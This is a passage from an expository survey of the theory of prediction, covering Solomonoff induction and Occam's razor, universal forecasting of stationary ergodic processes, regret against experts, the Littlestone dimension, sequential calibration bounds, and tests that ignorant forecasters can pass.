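Neth does not examine how approximations are made, so his argument shows that they are not guaranteed to agree, but not that sensible ones usually disagree. Two mixtures of the same list of candidates, with any positive weights, assign probability zero to the same events and therefore converge to each other. A defender could fix a computable list, for instance by setting a time limit for the programs. Neth replies that any such restriction excludes some computable sequences in advance, which the theory was supposed to avoid. The restriction may do little harm in practice, but it is an assumption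 about the world and needs its own defence.

Neth also considers a defender who holds M's incomputable probabilities as real beliefs and uses approximations only to calculate and report them. This would escape the dilemma if such beliefs were possible. He doubts that they are, because plausibly any physical reasoner, human or artificial, can represent and act on only a computable prior.

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

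Hutter finds two principles in the formula for M. One is Occam's razor, which is to prefer simple explanations. The other, which he credits to Epicurus, is to keep every explanation that fits the data. Every program consistent with the data contributes to M, and shorter programs contribute more. Since the shortest programs dominate the sum, M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). The probability of a continuation y is then roughly 2^(−K(y|x)), where K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. M therefore assigns higher probability to continuations that are easier to describe given the past.

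Hutter warns that 2^(−K(x)) cannot replace M. Any single symbol has a description of a few bits, so the approximation is of little use for forecasts made one symbol at a time. The convergence proof also requires the forecasts for successive symbols to multiply exactly to the probability of the whole string, and 2^(−K(x)) does not meet this requirement.

Sterkenburg questions whether the theory's results depend on simplicity. The proof that M converges uses only dominance, which holds for any positive weights. He also points out that universal machines yield the same family of predictors when fed other random inputs, such as tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. The probability of a program then depends on how many ones it contains as well as on its length, so a shorter program is not always more probable.

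The weights affect how quickly M learns, because its error bound is lower for simpler environments. This helps if the environment is simple on the chosen machine, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it is.

Some preference for simplicity is also unavoidable in any mixture of infinitely many candidates. Because the weights sum to at most 1, only finitely many can exceed any given positive amount, so every sufficiently long program must have a tiny weight. But this holds on every machine, including the one on which ten zeros followed by ones is the simplest sequence, so it gives no reason to prefer one machine's notion of simplicity over another's.

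Sterkenburg thinks the advice to prefer simplicity gives almost no guidance in choosing a computable predictor. Every predictor corresponds to a code that gives short descriptions to the strings to which the predictor assigns high probability, so every predictor favours simplicity by its own measure. In his view, the advice to approximate M means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He recommends examining the assumptions built into a learning method and asking which kinds of data they suit.

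## Forecasting stationary processes without a model

Solomonoff's guarantee covers only computable environments. Statisticians often drop that restriction and assume instead that the statistics of the process don't change over time. A process is stationary if any string is as likely to appear at one time as at another. It is also ergodic if, with probability 1, the share of positions at which each string appears in a single sequence converges to that string's probability as the sequence grows. Repeated tosses of a coin are stationary and ergodic, even if the coin's bias is an incomputable number. So are many processes in which the next symbol depends on the entire past. A sequence of 10^100 zeros followed by endless ones is not stationary, because its statistics change.

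Forecasting is easy if the next symbol depends only on, say, the last ten. The forecaster finds every earlier occurrence of the last ten symbols and calculates how often a 1 came next. A binary sequence has only 1,024 such contexts, and ergodicity makes the frequencies converge for each of them, so the forecast error goes to zero. If the next symbol can depend on the entire past, the forecaster must decide how many symbols to match, because longer contexts carry more information but recur less often.

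### Cover's two questions

In 1975 the information theorist Thomas Cover asked what a forecaster can achieve when it knows only that a binary process is stationary and ergodic. *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (Morvai, Yakowitz and Algoet, 1997) discusses two of his questions, one about looking backward and one about moving forward.

In the backward question, the forecaster estimates the probability that a single symbol, such as today's, is a 1. It learns yesterday's symbol, then the one from the day before, and so on. Can its estimates converge, with probability 1, to the true probability given the entire past? In the forward question, the forecaster starts on some day and forecasts each new symbol from those seen since the start. Can its error go to zero with probability 1, so that every late forecast is accurate?

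Donald Ornstein showed in 1978 that backward estimation is possible. His estimator needs enormous amounts of data, and so does a later, simpler one that averages the symbols observed at selected past moments. Morvai and colleagues report that, for processes that stay partly random, the record needed to collect k samples eventually grows at least as fast as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with k. A tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits. They knew of no data set, real or simulated, on which anyone had tried the estimators that converge with probability 1.

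No forecaster succeeds at the forward problem for every stationary ergodic process. David Bailey proved this in his 1976 thesis, and Boris Ryabko proved it independently in 1988.

The two answers are compatible. Because the process is stationary, a forecaster with n past symbols is equally likely to make a large error whether it works forward or backward, and this probability goes to zero as n grows. But the backward forecaster keeps improving its estimate for one symbol, while the forward forecaster must predict a new symbol in every round. The forward forecaster may therefore still make infinitely many large errors, even as they become less and less likely.

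### A process that catches the forecaster out

Bailey never published his proof and Ryabko only sketched his, so Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998) published a simplified version of Ryabko's in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*. For any forecaster, the proof constructs a process on which that forecaster fails. The process is a hidden Markov chain, which moves at random between states. The next state depends only on the current one, and the observer sees only a symbol for each state.

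| State | Next state | Symbol shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 6, ... | One higher or back to 0, with probability 1/2 each | 1 |
| 3, 5, 7, ... | One higher or back to 0, with probability 1/2 each | 0 or 1, as the designer chooses |

The chain repeatedly climbs from state 0 and falls back. In the long run, it spends a quarter of its time in state 0, a quarter in state 1, and a fraction 2^(−s) in each higher state s. If the starting state is drawn with these probabilities, the process is stationary.

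Whenever the chain shows a 1, an observer can work out its exact state. The string 001 appears only when the chain passes through states 0, 1 and 2, so the observer can find the most recent 001 and count from there. But the observer doesn't know in advance which symbols the designer has chosen for the odd states from 3 upwards.

Suppose the chain starts in state 0 and reaches state 2k for the first time. It has never visited state 2k + 1, so the data contain no information about that state's symbol. The next symbol will be a 1 only if the chain climbs to state 2k + 1 and that state shows a 1. The chain climbs with probability 1/2, so the true probability of a 1 is 1/2 if the designer chose 1 for that state and 0 if the designer chose 0. The designer can therefore make any forecast wrong by at least 1/4, by choosing 0 if the forecaster gives a 1 a probability of at least 1/4 and choosing 1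 otherwise.

The forecast may depend on the route by which the chain reached state 2k, so one symbol may defeat the forecaster on some routes and the other symbol on the rest. The designer picks the symbol that defeats it on the more probable group of routes. The chain starts in state 0 with probability 1/4, so this group has probability at least 1/8. This holds for every k, and when infinitely many events each have probability at least 1/8, infinitely many of them occur with probability at least 1/8. So for every forecaster there is a stationary ergodic process on which, with probability at least 1/8, the forecast is off by at least 1/4 infinitely often.

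Like Putnam's argument, the proof uses the forecaster's rule to choose the data. It also applies to uncomputable forecasters, because the designer's choices need not be computable either.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that the difficulty doesn't come from long memory. The process is a Markov chain in which each state shows a different real number, so the observer always knows the state, and the forecaster only has to estimate the expected next number given the current one. With probability at least 1/8, its estimate is off by at least 1/8 infinitely often, because there are infinitely many states and the chain keeps reaching ones the forecaster has no data on.

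### Accuracy on average

The designer can force errors only rarely. A climb and fall takes four steps on average and reaches state 2k with probability 2^(−(2k−2)), so the chain first reaches state 2k after about 4^k steps. Reaching state 20 takes about a million steps, so the designer gets only about ten chances to force an error in the first million rounds. A forecaster that counts what follows each context learns a state's symbol soon after the chain starts visiting it, which leaves a few dozen errors of 1/4 that add almost nothing to an average over a million rounds.

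Bailey proved that if a forecaster uses Ornstein's estimator to predict each next outcome, its average error goes to zero with probability 1 on every stationary ergodic process. The proof relies on an ergodic theorem, which equates long-run averages with expected values. Such a theorem can show that the share of rounds with large errors goes to zero, but it cannot rule out a large error in any particular round.

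Paul Algoet proved a corresponding result for wrong guesses. Let L* be the error rate of an informed predictor that also knows the infinite past, which is 30% for the 0.7 coin. No predictor has a long-run error rate below L*, and a single predictor achieves L* on every stationary ergodic process. *A simple randomized algorithm for sequential prediction of ergodic time series* (Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai, 1999) derives the existence of such a predictor from the results of Ornstein and Bailey. If a forecaster guesses the symbol it estimates to be more likely, and its estimate is off by d, its probability of a wrong guess is at most 2d above the minimum. When the average of d goes to zero, so does the average excess.

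Their own algorithm is much more practical. It combines simple predictors, one for each context length k. Predictor k finds the earlier occurrences of the last k symbols and guesses whichever symbol followed them more often. Each wrong guess reduces a predictor's weight by a fixed factor, and the algorithm guesses 1 with a probability equal to the weighted share of predictors that guess 1. At rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, it resets the weights and adds predictors that use longer contexts.

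On every binary sequence, whatever its source, the algorithm's expected error rate after n rounds exceeds that of the best context length by at most

2.01 √((log n + 1)/n).

This is 21 percentage points after a thousand rounds and 0.9 after a million. The best context length may itself do worse than L*. For a stationary ergodic process, that gap closes as n grows, but the theorem gives no rate.

A predictor that succeeds on average for all these processes can be computable, unlike Solomonoff's. Dębowski and Steifer (2020) show in *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points* that prediction by partial matching, an existing data-compression method, provides one. Reversing its predictions still produces a sequence it always gets wrong, but that sequence is not a typical run of any stationary ergodic process. They also prove that any compression method that is optimal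 for all these processes yields such a predictor, provided it never assigns a symbol too low a probability. They leave open whether this condition is necessary.

Forecasters can also aim for accuracy at selected times instead of in every round. *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series* (2008) surveys methods that choose when to issue a forecast.

### No guaranteed speed

No bound on the average loss after n rounds can hold for all stationary processes at once. To see why, suppose a random block of 1,000 bits repeats forever, starting at a random position in the block. For a fixed block, this process is stationary and ergodic. The informed predictor knows the block but not the starting position, so its total log loss is at most log 1000, about 10 bits. To anyone else, the first 1,000 symbols look like fair coin tosses. So for any predictor, some block gives an expected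 regret of at least 990 bits after 1,000 rounds. The same argument works for blocks of any length.

In this example, the process changes with n. Even for a fixed process, the average regret need not eventually fall at any known rate, as Shields (1993) proved in *Universal redundancy rates do not exist*. His theorem is about lossless codes, but it applies to predictors because a code's length in bits corresponds to a predictor's total log loss. For any predictor and any function that grows even slightly more slowly than n, such as n/log n, there is an ergodic process on which the predictor's expected regret exceeds that function for infinitely many n. *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) notes that this remains true even if the function is multiplied by a constant that depends on the process.

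The processes in Shields's proof had zero entropy, so an informed predictor's log loss per symbol tends to zero. *Universal Redundancy Rates for the Class of B-Processes Do Not Exist* (1995) extends the theorem to B-processes that are almost as random as fair coin tosses. A B-process is the result of applying the same rule at every position in a stream of independent draws. Most standard models are B-processes, including aperiodic Markov chains and the aperiodic renewal processes for which Han and colleagues found regret of order √n. Rates therefore exist for some families of B-processes but not for the whole class.

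Statisticians often obtain convergence rates by assuming mixing, which means that the distant past and the future are nearly independent. Without this assumption, some standard methods fail. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz consider a method that divides the real line into small intervals and averages the values that followed earlier observations in the same interval as the current one. On one stationary ergodic process, with a suitable choice of intervals, its estimate is off by at least 0.5 infinitely often with probability at least 1/2, because the current value keeps falling into intervals that contain no earlier data. Morvai and colleagues wrote in 1997 that essentially no method existed for testing whether a process is mixing, so anyone who relied on such a rate could not check the assumption behind it.

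### When the process is outside the model class

In his 1988 paper, Boris Ryabko also constructed a predictor whose average expected log-loss regret goes to zero on every stationary process. It is a mixture, over all k, of predictors for processes with a memory of k symbols, and it works even though most stationary processes have unlimited memory. Daniil Ryabko generalized this result in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009). He proved that if any predictor achieves vanishing average regret on every process in a class, so does a mixture of countably many members of the class. The class need not be countable or described by parameters, and its processes need not be stationary. The same holds when strong merging replaces vanishing average regret as the criterion.

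The 2020 book *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* adds a bound for a finite number of rounds, n. For any class of processes and any predictor, there is a mixture of members of the class whose expected total log loss exceeds the predictor's by at most 8 log n bits, plus a term of order log log n, on every process in the class. After a million rounds, the main term is about 160 bits. A forecaster therefore loses little by considering only mixtures when the process belongs to the class (the realizable case), although the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the right one.

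When the true process lies outside the model class, Bayesian mixtures can fail completely. Ryabko constructs a class for which some predictor has vanishing average regret against every member, whatever the source of the data, while every Bayesian mixture of the members has regret that grows in proportion to n. The class is so large that a mixture must give its members exponentially small weights, and each member already gives low probability to the data on which it does well. He concludes that it is better to choose a model class large enough to contain the true process, even if accurate forecasts then become impossible. The failure requires an uncountable class, because a mixture over a countable class can give every member positive weight, and its average regret against each member then vanishes.

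People fit stationary models to stock prices or text hoping that one will forecast well enough, though they rarely believe that the data are stationary. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process ...*, prove that no single predictor can succeed on every process that some stationary model forecasts well enough.

For any binary sequence x₁, x₂, ..., some stationary predictor forecasts it well. The proof uses a Markov chain on states 1, 2, 3, ... that moves from state j to j + 1 with probability j²/(j + 1)² and otherwise returns to state 1. In state j it outputs the symbol xⱼ. The probability of climbing n steps from state 1 without a return is 1/(n + 1)², so the chain's total log loss on the sequence is at most 2 log(n + 1) bits plus a constant, or about 41 bits after a million symbols. A predictor that did as well as every stationary predictor would therefore have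 to learn to predict every binary sequence, which the reversal argument rules out.

Boris Ryabko's mixture forecasts typical runs of this chain well, but those runs keep returning to state 1, whereas the given sequence corresponds to a run that climbs forever. A predictor can therefore succeed on every process in a class and still fail on a sequence that some member of the class forecasts well. This result depends on chains with infinitely many states. A universal predictor exists if the comparison class contains only hidden Markov chains with finitely many states.

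### Data on which learning is possible

Steve Hanneke applied a similar idea to classification. In the online version, an object arrives in each round, the learner guesses its label, and then the true label appears. A fixed but unknown function determines the labels, and the learner's average loss should go to zero whatever that function is. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) assumes only that the process generating the objects allows some learning rule to achieve this, which not every process does. Hanneke calls a rule optimistically universal if it succeeds on every process where some rule succeeds.

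He constructed such a rule for learners that see labels only for an initial stretch but continue to see new objects. His condition on the data is that whenever sets of objects shrink to nothing, the expected long-run share of objects that fall into them must shrink to zero too. The sequence of objects 1, 2, 3, ... violates this condition. The sets "all numbers from k upwards" shrink to nothing as k grows, but each set contains every object from the kth onwards, so the long-run share stays at one.

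When labels continue to arrive and the loss has an upper limit, a weaker condition is enough: however the possible objects are divided into countably many groups, the number of groups that the data have entered after n rounds must grow more slowly than n. This is necessary because a function can give each group an arbitrary label, and the learner has no evidence about a group it has never seen. Moïse Blanchard proved in *Universal Online Learning* (2022) that the condition is also sufficient. His rule gives each object the label of the most similar earlier one, but discards an earlier object after using it a fixed number of times. Ordinary nearest-neighbour rules, which lack this limit, are not optimistically universal.

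When losses are unbounded, a single new object can cause an arbitrarily large one. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) proves that memorizing labels is then optimistically universal, meaning that it learns whenever any method can. Learning is therefore possible only when the data contain finitely many distinct objects.

What these conditions allow in sequence prediction depends on the choice of object. If the object is the entire past, it never repeats, so the conditions fail on every sequence. If the object is the last ten binary symbols and these determine the next one, a learner that memorizes what followed each of the 1,024 possible objects makes at most 1,024 errors.

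## Forecasting sequences chosen by an adversary

The guarantees for stationary processes can fail when the statistics of the data change over time. A different approach assumes nothing about the data and compares the forecaster with a set of N experts. An expert is anything that issues a forecast in each round, such as a person, a program or the fixed rule "always guess 1". The forecaster sees the experts' forecasts before making its own. Its regret is how much worse it does than the expert that does best on the whole sequence. An adversary who knows the forecaster's method may choose the sequence to make this regret large.

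### Why the forecaster must randomise

In the 1960s Thomas Cover pointed out that an adversary can defeat any deterministic forecaster, even when the forecaster is compared with only two experts, one that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1. The adversary picks the opposite of each guess, so the forecaster is wrong in all n rounds. Exactly one expert is right in each round, so the two experts' errors add up to n and the better expert makes at most n/2. The forecaster's regret is therefore at least n/2.

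The forecaster can prevent this by drawing its guess at random after the adversary has fixed the symbol. If it tosses a fair coin in every round, its expected number of errors is n/2 on every sequence. To achieve low regret, it must also learn which expert to follow, because on the sequence 1, 1, 1, ... the second expert makes no errors.

### The exponentially weighted forecaster

The standard method gives every expert a weight of 1 at the start and then repeats three steps.

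1. Pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copy its guess.
2. Observe the symbol and note each expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a fixed positive number called the learning rate.

An expert with total loss Lᵢ then has weight e^(−ηLᵢ). With η = 0.06, each error reduces an expert's weight by about 6%. An expert ten errors behind the leader has about 55% of the leader's weight, and one a hundred errors behind has about 0.2%.

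The regret bound comes from following the total weight of all experts. The total starts at N. After n rounds it is at least e^(−ηL*), where L* is the best expert's loss, because the best expert's own weight is part of it. In each round, the total shrinks by a factor equal to the average of e^(−η × loss) over the experts, weighted by the forecaster's picking probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows that this factor is at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the forecaster's expected loss in that round. If L is the forecaster's total expected loss, multiplying the factors gives

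e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²n/8),

and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηn/8.

A small learning rate makes the first term large, because the forecaster is slow to abandon bad experts. A large one makes the second term large, because the forecaster overreacts to short runs of luck. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln N / n), and the bound becomes

regret ≤ √((n/2) ln N).

For 10,000 rounds and 100 experts, this bound is about 152 units of loss, or 1.5 extra errors per hundred rounds. A million experts would raise it only to 263. If n isn't known in advance, the forecaster can restart with a new learning rate at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, which multiplies the bound by less than 3.5.

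No forecaster can guarantee much less regret than the upper bound. Suppose a fair coin determines every symbol, and each of the 100 experts guesses by tossing its own coin. Any forecaster then expects 5,000 errors in 10,000 rounds. So does each expert, but the experts' totals vary with a standard deviation of 50, and the luckiest expert makes about 4,875 errors on average. The forecaster's expected regret is therefore about 125, so there must be some sequence and set of expert guesses for which its regret is at least that large. When n and N are both large, the luckiest expert's lead is close to (√n/2) × √(2 ln N), which equals √((n/2) ln N), so nobody can improve the constant in the upper bound.

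### Losses that allow constant regret

Under log loss, a Bayesian mixture that starts with equal weights on N experts has a regret of at most log N, or 6.6 bits for 100 experts, however long the sequence. The mixture is an exponentially weighted forecaster with η = 1 and losses in natural logarithms. Here e^(−loss) is the probability that an expert gave to the symbol, and the weighted average of these probabilities is exactly the probability that the mixture gave to it. The proof therefore needs no inequality in each round, so the term ηn/8 disappears from the bound.

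The random-coin argument also fails under log loss, because log loss penalizes an expert who guesses at random with false confidence. Suppose an expert assigns a probability of 0.9 to a randomly chosen symbol in every round while a fair coin produces the data. Its expected log loss is 1.74 bits per round, compared with 1 bit for a forecaster who always assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol. After n rounds, luck changes the expert's total by an amount of order √n, but its expected disadvantage is 0.74n bits.

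Squared error also penalises false confidence. If the forecaster predicts with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities and η = 1/2, its regret is at most 2 ln N, or 9.2 for 100 experts. Regret of order √n arises when the forecaster must commit to a guess and gains nothing from expressing doubt.

Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, obtains guarantees competitive with those of the Aggregating Algorithm, a general form of exponential weighting. His method also works when experts "second-guess" the forecaster by basing their advice on its current prediction, provided small changes in the prediction cause only small changes in the advice.

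### Infinite classes and the Littlestone dimension

A bound that grows with ln N gives no guarantee for an infinite set of equally weighted experts. In 1988 Nick Littlestone found a quantity that can replace log N. In his setting, an object arrives in each round and the forecaster guesses its label, 0 or 1. The experts are a class of functions that each assign a label to every object.

A binary tree can have an object at every branching point, with one branch for the label 0 and the other for the label 1. The Littlestone dimension of a class of functions is the greatest depth d of a complete tree of this kind in which, for every path from top to bottom, some function in the class gives each object on the path the label of the branch taken. If there are such trees of every depth, the dimension is infinite.

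An adversary can use the tree to force d errors on a deterministic forecaster. It presents the object at the top, declares the forecaster's guess wrong, follows the branch for the correct label and presents the next object. After d rounds, the forecaster has made d errors, even though some function in the class fits all the labels.

Littlestone also gave a method that makes at most d errors whenever some function in the class is always right. It keeps the functions that agree with all labels so far and splits them by the label they give to the new object. It guesses the label of the group with the higher dimension. The two groups cannot both have the full dimension d, since joining their trees under the new object would give a tree of depth d + 1. Each error therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining class by at least one.

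A class of N functions has a dimension of at most log₂ N, because a tree of depth d needs 2^d different functions. Infinite classes can have a low dimension too. For example, the class of functions that give the label 1 to a single number and 0 to all others has dimension 1, because a forecaster can guess 0 until its first error reveals the number.

Threshold functions, which give the label 1 to every number at or above some cutoff between 0 and 1, have infinite dimension. The adversary presents 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and keeps halving the interval in which the cutoff may lie. If it chooses each label by tossing a coin, even a randomised forecaster is wrong in half of the rounds on average, although some threshold fits every label. The same class is easy to learn when the numbers are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A forecaster can then avoid mistakes except when a new number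 falls between the closest earlier examples on either side of the cutoff, which becomes less likely as examples accumulate.

Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz extended the theory in 2009 to cases where every function in the class makes errors. A randomised forecaster can guarantee sublinear regret on every sequence, with one bound for the whole class, exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. The regret is of order √(dn), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the Littlestone dimension and n is the number of predictions.

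Legg's short predictor learns every sequence that eventually repeats, but no single bound on its errors holds for all of them. Every finite string is the beginning of some such sequence, so if the objects are the indices of the rounds (1, 2, 3, ...), the class has infinite dimension. An adversary can force any number of errors before the sequence starts to repeat.

### Calibration on every sequence

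Calibration does not require a set of experts. For each probability p that the forecaster uses, let r(p) be the number of rounds with that forecast and m(p) the number of ones among them. The calibration error after n rounds is

Σ |m(p) − p · r(p)|,

summed over all the forecasts used. A forecaster is calibrated if this sum grows more slowly than n.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being accurate. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, describe a period in which it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. A forecaster who announces a 100% chance of rain throughout the first half and 0% throughout the second is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who announces 50% every day. Accuracy is hard to judge without a benchmark because one generally can't tell a forecaster's failure from noise in the outcomes, as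 Qiao and Valiant point out in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020). Calibration is a reasonable demand whether or not the data are noisy.

Oakes's argument shows that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a randomised forecaster can. Their technical report came out in 1991 and the published paper in 1998. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

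An example from Qiao and Valiant makes the result less surprising. Suppose too few ones have followed forecasts of 0.4 and too many have followed forecasts of 0.6, with a discrepancy of at least one in each case. The forecaster picks one of these two forecasts at random, with equal probability. If the next symbol is a 1, picking 0.4 reduces the shortage of ones by 0.6, while picking 0.6 increases the surplus by 0.4. If the symbol is a 0, picking 0.4 increases the shortage by 0.4, while picking 0.6 reduces the surplus by 0.6. In both cases the calibration error falls by 0.1 on average, even though the forecaster knows nothing about the symbol.

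Foster's 1999 procedure handles the opposite arrangement. Its forecasts lie on a grid from 0 to 1. The forecast 0 can never have a shortage of ones and the forecast 1 can never have a surplus, so unless some forecast is currently exact, one with a surplus lies directly below one with a shortage. Suppose that 0.4 has a surplus of ten ones and 0.5 has a shortage of ten. If the forecaster draws each with probability 1/2, the calibration error rises by 0.05 on average, whichever symbol appears. This increase is half the gap between the two forecasts, so a finer grid makes it smaller. When the two discrepancies differ in size, the forecaster less often draws the forecast with the larger one.

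These calculations assume that the adversary chooses each symbol without seeing the forecast just drawn, though it may know the procedure and all past forecasts. Otherwise, in the first example, it would choose 0 after a forecast of 0.4 and 1 after a forecast of 0.6, and the calibration error would rise by 0.4 every time. The weather plausibly satisfies this assumption because it does not react to the forecast, but a market may violate it if traders read the forecast before they act.

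Hart's proof shows how long calibration takes. Suppose first that a "rainmaker" decides the weather and the forecaster knows its strategy, which may be random. Each day the forecaster computes the probability of rain and announces the nearest of the ten values 5%, 15%, ..., 95%. Rounding adds at most 5 percentage points to the average calibration error, and after 1,000 days random variation adds at most another 5 in expectation.

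By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the forecaster doesn't need to know the adversary's strategy. In a finite game where players can randomize, if one player can achieve a certain expected payoff against each strategy of the other when it is known in advance, then a single random strategy guarantees at least that payoff against all of them. The theorem proves that this strategy exists but does not show how to construct it.

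A forecaster who chooses among k evenly spaced probabilities can bring the expected average calibration error down to 1/k in k³ days, so reaching an error of 1% takes a million days. The expected total calibration error over n days therefore grows no faster than n^(2/3).

### The best rate of calibration

A fair coin gives the simplest lower bound on calibration error. A forecaster who says 1/2 in every round has an expected calibration error of about 0.4√n after n rounds, because the number of ones varies by chance. For more than two decades, √n and n^(2/3) were the best known lower and upper bounds.

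Qiao and Valiant explain why it is hard to force an error of order n^(2/3). Suppose an adversary tosses a hundred coins in turn, 10,000 times each, with probabilities 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1 of producing a one. A forecaster who always announces the true probability accumulates a separate error for each coin, and these errors add up to about 3,100. A forecaster who announces 0.505, the average of these probabilities, in all million rounds has an expected error of only about 330, because deviations in opposite directions partly cancel.

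A forecaster can also hide past errors by making forecasts it knows are wrong. Suppose the sequence consists of fair coin tosses, then a long run of ones, then a long run of zeros, and the forecaster knows when each run occurs. It forecasts 1/2 for every toss. If fewer than half the tosses were ones, it can keep forecasting 1/2 during the run of ones until exactly half the outcomes it gave that forecast are ones. If more than half were ones, it can do the same during the run of zeros. Either way, its calibration error falls to zero.

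Qiao and Valiant's adversary blocks both strategies. If the error becomes large, the adversary repeats a single symbol until the end, and at least half of the error remains. It also moves its probabilities away from values that would help the forecaster correct old errors. For example, after a surplus of ones at the forecast 1/2, it generates ones with probability 3/4, so further forecasts of 1/2 increase the surplus on average. A refined version of this adversary forces an error of order n^0.528.

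Dagan and colleagues improved both bounds by analysing a simpler game on a row of n cells. In each round, the first player points to an empty cell and the second writes a plus or minus sign in it. Before writing, the second player may erase minus signs to the left of the cell and plus signs to its right. The cells correspond roughly to forecasts, and the signs to errors that the forecaster has not yet cancelled. Dagan and colleagues proved that the second player can keep the number of surviving signs below order n^(1−ε) for some small ε > 0, which gives a forecaster with a calibration error of order n^(2/3 − ε/18). They also found an adversary that forces an error of order n^0.54389 even though it ignores the forecaster's past forecasts.

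Their proof gave neither a value for ε nor an efficient forecaster. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) supplied a forecaster whose computing time over n rounds grows like n^3.5 log n. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3. The table compares the bounds and gives their values for a million rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

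| Source | Type of bound | Order of the error | Value for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | Upper | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson | Upper | n^0.66294 | 9,500 |
| Dagan and colleagues | Lower | n^0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Qiao and Valiant | Lower | n^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Fair coin | Lower | n^0.5 | 1,000 |

The exponent 2/3 is correct for a stricter requirement called multicalibration, in which the forecaster must be calibrated on several groups of rounds at once. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves this with an adversary that tells the forecaster the true probability in every round. The three groups are the rounds in which the forecast is well above that probability, the rounds in which it is well below, and the remaining rounds. Forecasts far from the true probability then produce errors in one of the first two groups, so the forecaster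 can't use them to cancel the noise in its accurate forecasts.

Ordinary calibration error is also very sensitive to small changes in the forecasts, because it puts forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4999 in separate groups. Laplace's rule has a calibration error of about 5,002 after 10,000 rounds of the alternating sequence that Oakes's construction produces for it. Yet moving the forecasts by a total of only 2.1 would make them all 1/2 and perfectly calibrated.

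Measures that group nearby forecasts together avoid this problem, so a deterministic forecaster can succeed under them. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, cite a deterministic method from 2025 whose forecasts are never more than a total of 2√n + 1 away from perfect calibration, on any sequence. They prove that √n is the best achievable order for such measures. A forecaster facing fair coin tosses can offset past errors with slightly biased forecasts, so the proof needs a different adversary. Ji and Gu's adversary makes ones more likely after a surplus of ones and less likely after a shortage, which makes past errors harder to offset.

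### Good records without knowledge

Regret compares a forecaster only with its experts. If the best of 100 experts is wrong in 6,000 of 10,000 rounds, the regret bound guarantees only that the exponentially weighted forecaster's expected number of errors is at most 6,152, while guessing by coin flip would give about 5,000. Adding 100 experts, each of which always guesses the opposite of one of the originals, raises the bound on regret to 163. But the best expert now makes at most 4,000 errors, so the forecaster's expected number of errors is at most 4,163. The choice of experts matters far more here than the method of combining them. Sterkenburg notes that Schurz's defence of induction relies on results of this kind.

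Calibration can be just as uninformative. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a tutorial, describes a family of algorithms that derive forecasts by correcting past mistakes, with no attempt to foresee the future. These algorithms are useful for producing calibrated forecasts, but they make it harder to tell from calibration whether a forecaster knows something.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, illustrate the problem using a test that compares the average forecast with the share of ones. A forecaster can pass by announcing 1 when its average has been too low, 0 when it has been too high, and 1/2 when it has been exact. After the first round, the sum of its forecasts differs from the number of ones by exactly 1/2, so after 1,000 rounds the average is off by only 0.0005. Yet on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... it forecasts the wrong symbol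 with certainty in every round after the first.

A calibration test would reject this forecaster but not Foster and Vohra's. More demanding tests can also be passed without knowing the true probabilities. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves that for any test that is unlikely to reject the true probabilities, there is a random strategy for choosing forecasts that is likely to pass on every sequence of outcomes. The argument resembles Hart's and uses a minimax theorem. If the source of the data is known, a forecaster is likely to pass by announcing the true probabilities, and the theorem then implies that a single random strategy is likely to pass whatever the source is.

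Olszewski and Sandroni's version covers every test that rejects an expert using only the data and forecasts so far. If such a test has a 95% chance of passing an expert who knows the true probabilities, an expert who knows nothing about them can pass with a probability as close to 95% as desired, whatever the data and however long the record. Shmaya (2008) extended the result to tests that need not reject at a finite time. In all these results, the expert knows the test in advance.

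A tester can do better by asking for a complete theory before any data arrive. The theory must give a forecast after every possible history, including histories that never occur. For example, it must give the chance of rain on Wednesday if it rains on Tuesday, even if Tuesday turns out to be dry. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test of such theories in *A nonmanipulable test*. The test uses a fixed list of sequences that come arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. Around each listed sequence, the tester places a neighbourhood so small that the announced theory gives it almost no probability, apart from any probability on the listed sequence itself. The test rejects the theory if the data sequence is not on the list but falls into these neighbourhoods however small the tester makes them. A true theory passes with probability 1. Whatever random method an ignorant expert uses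 to choose a theory, the theory is certain to fail on all sequences outside a meagre set.

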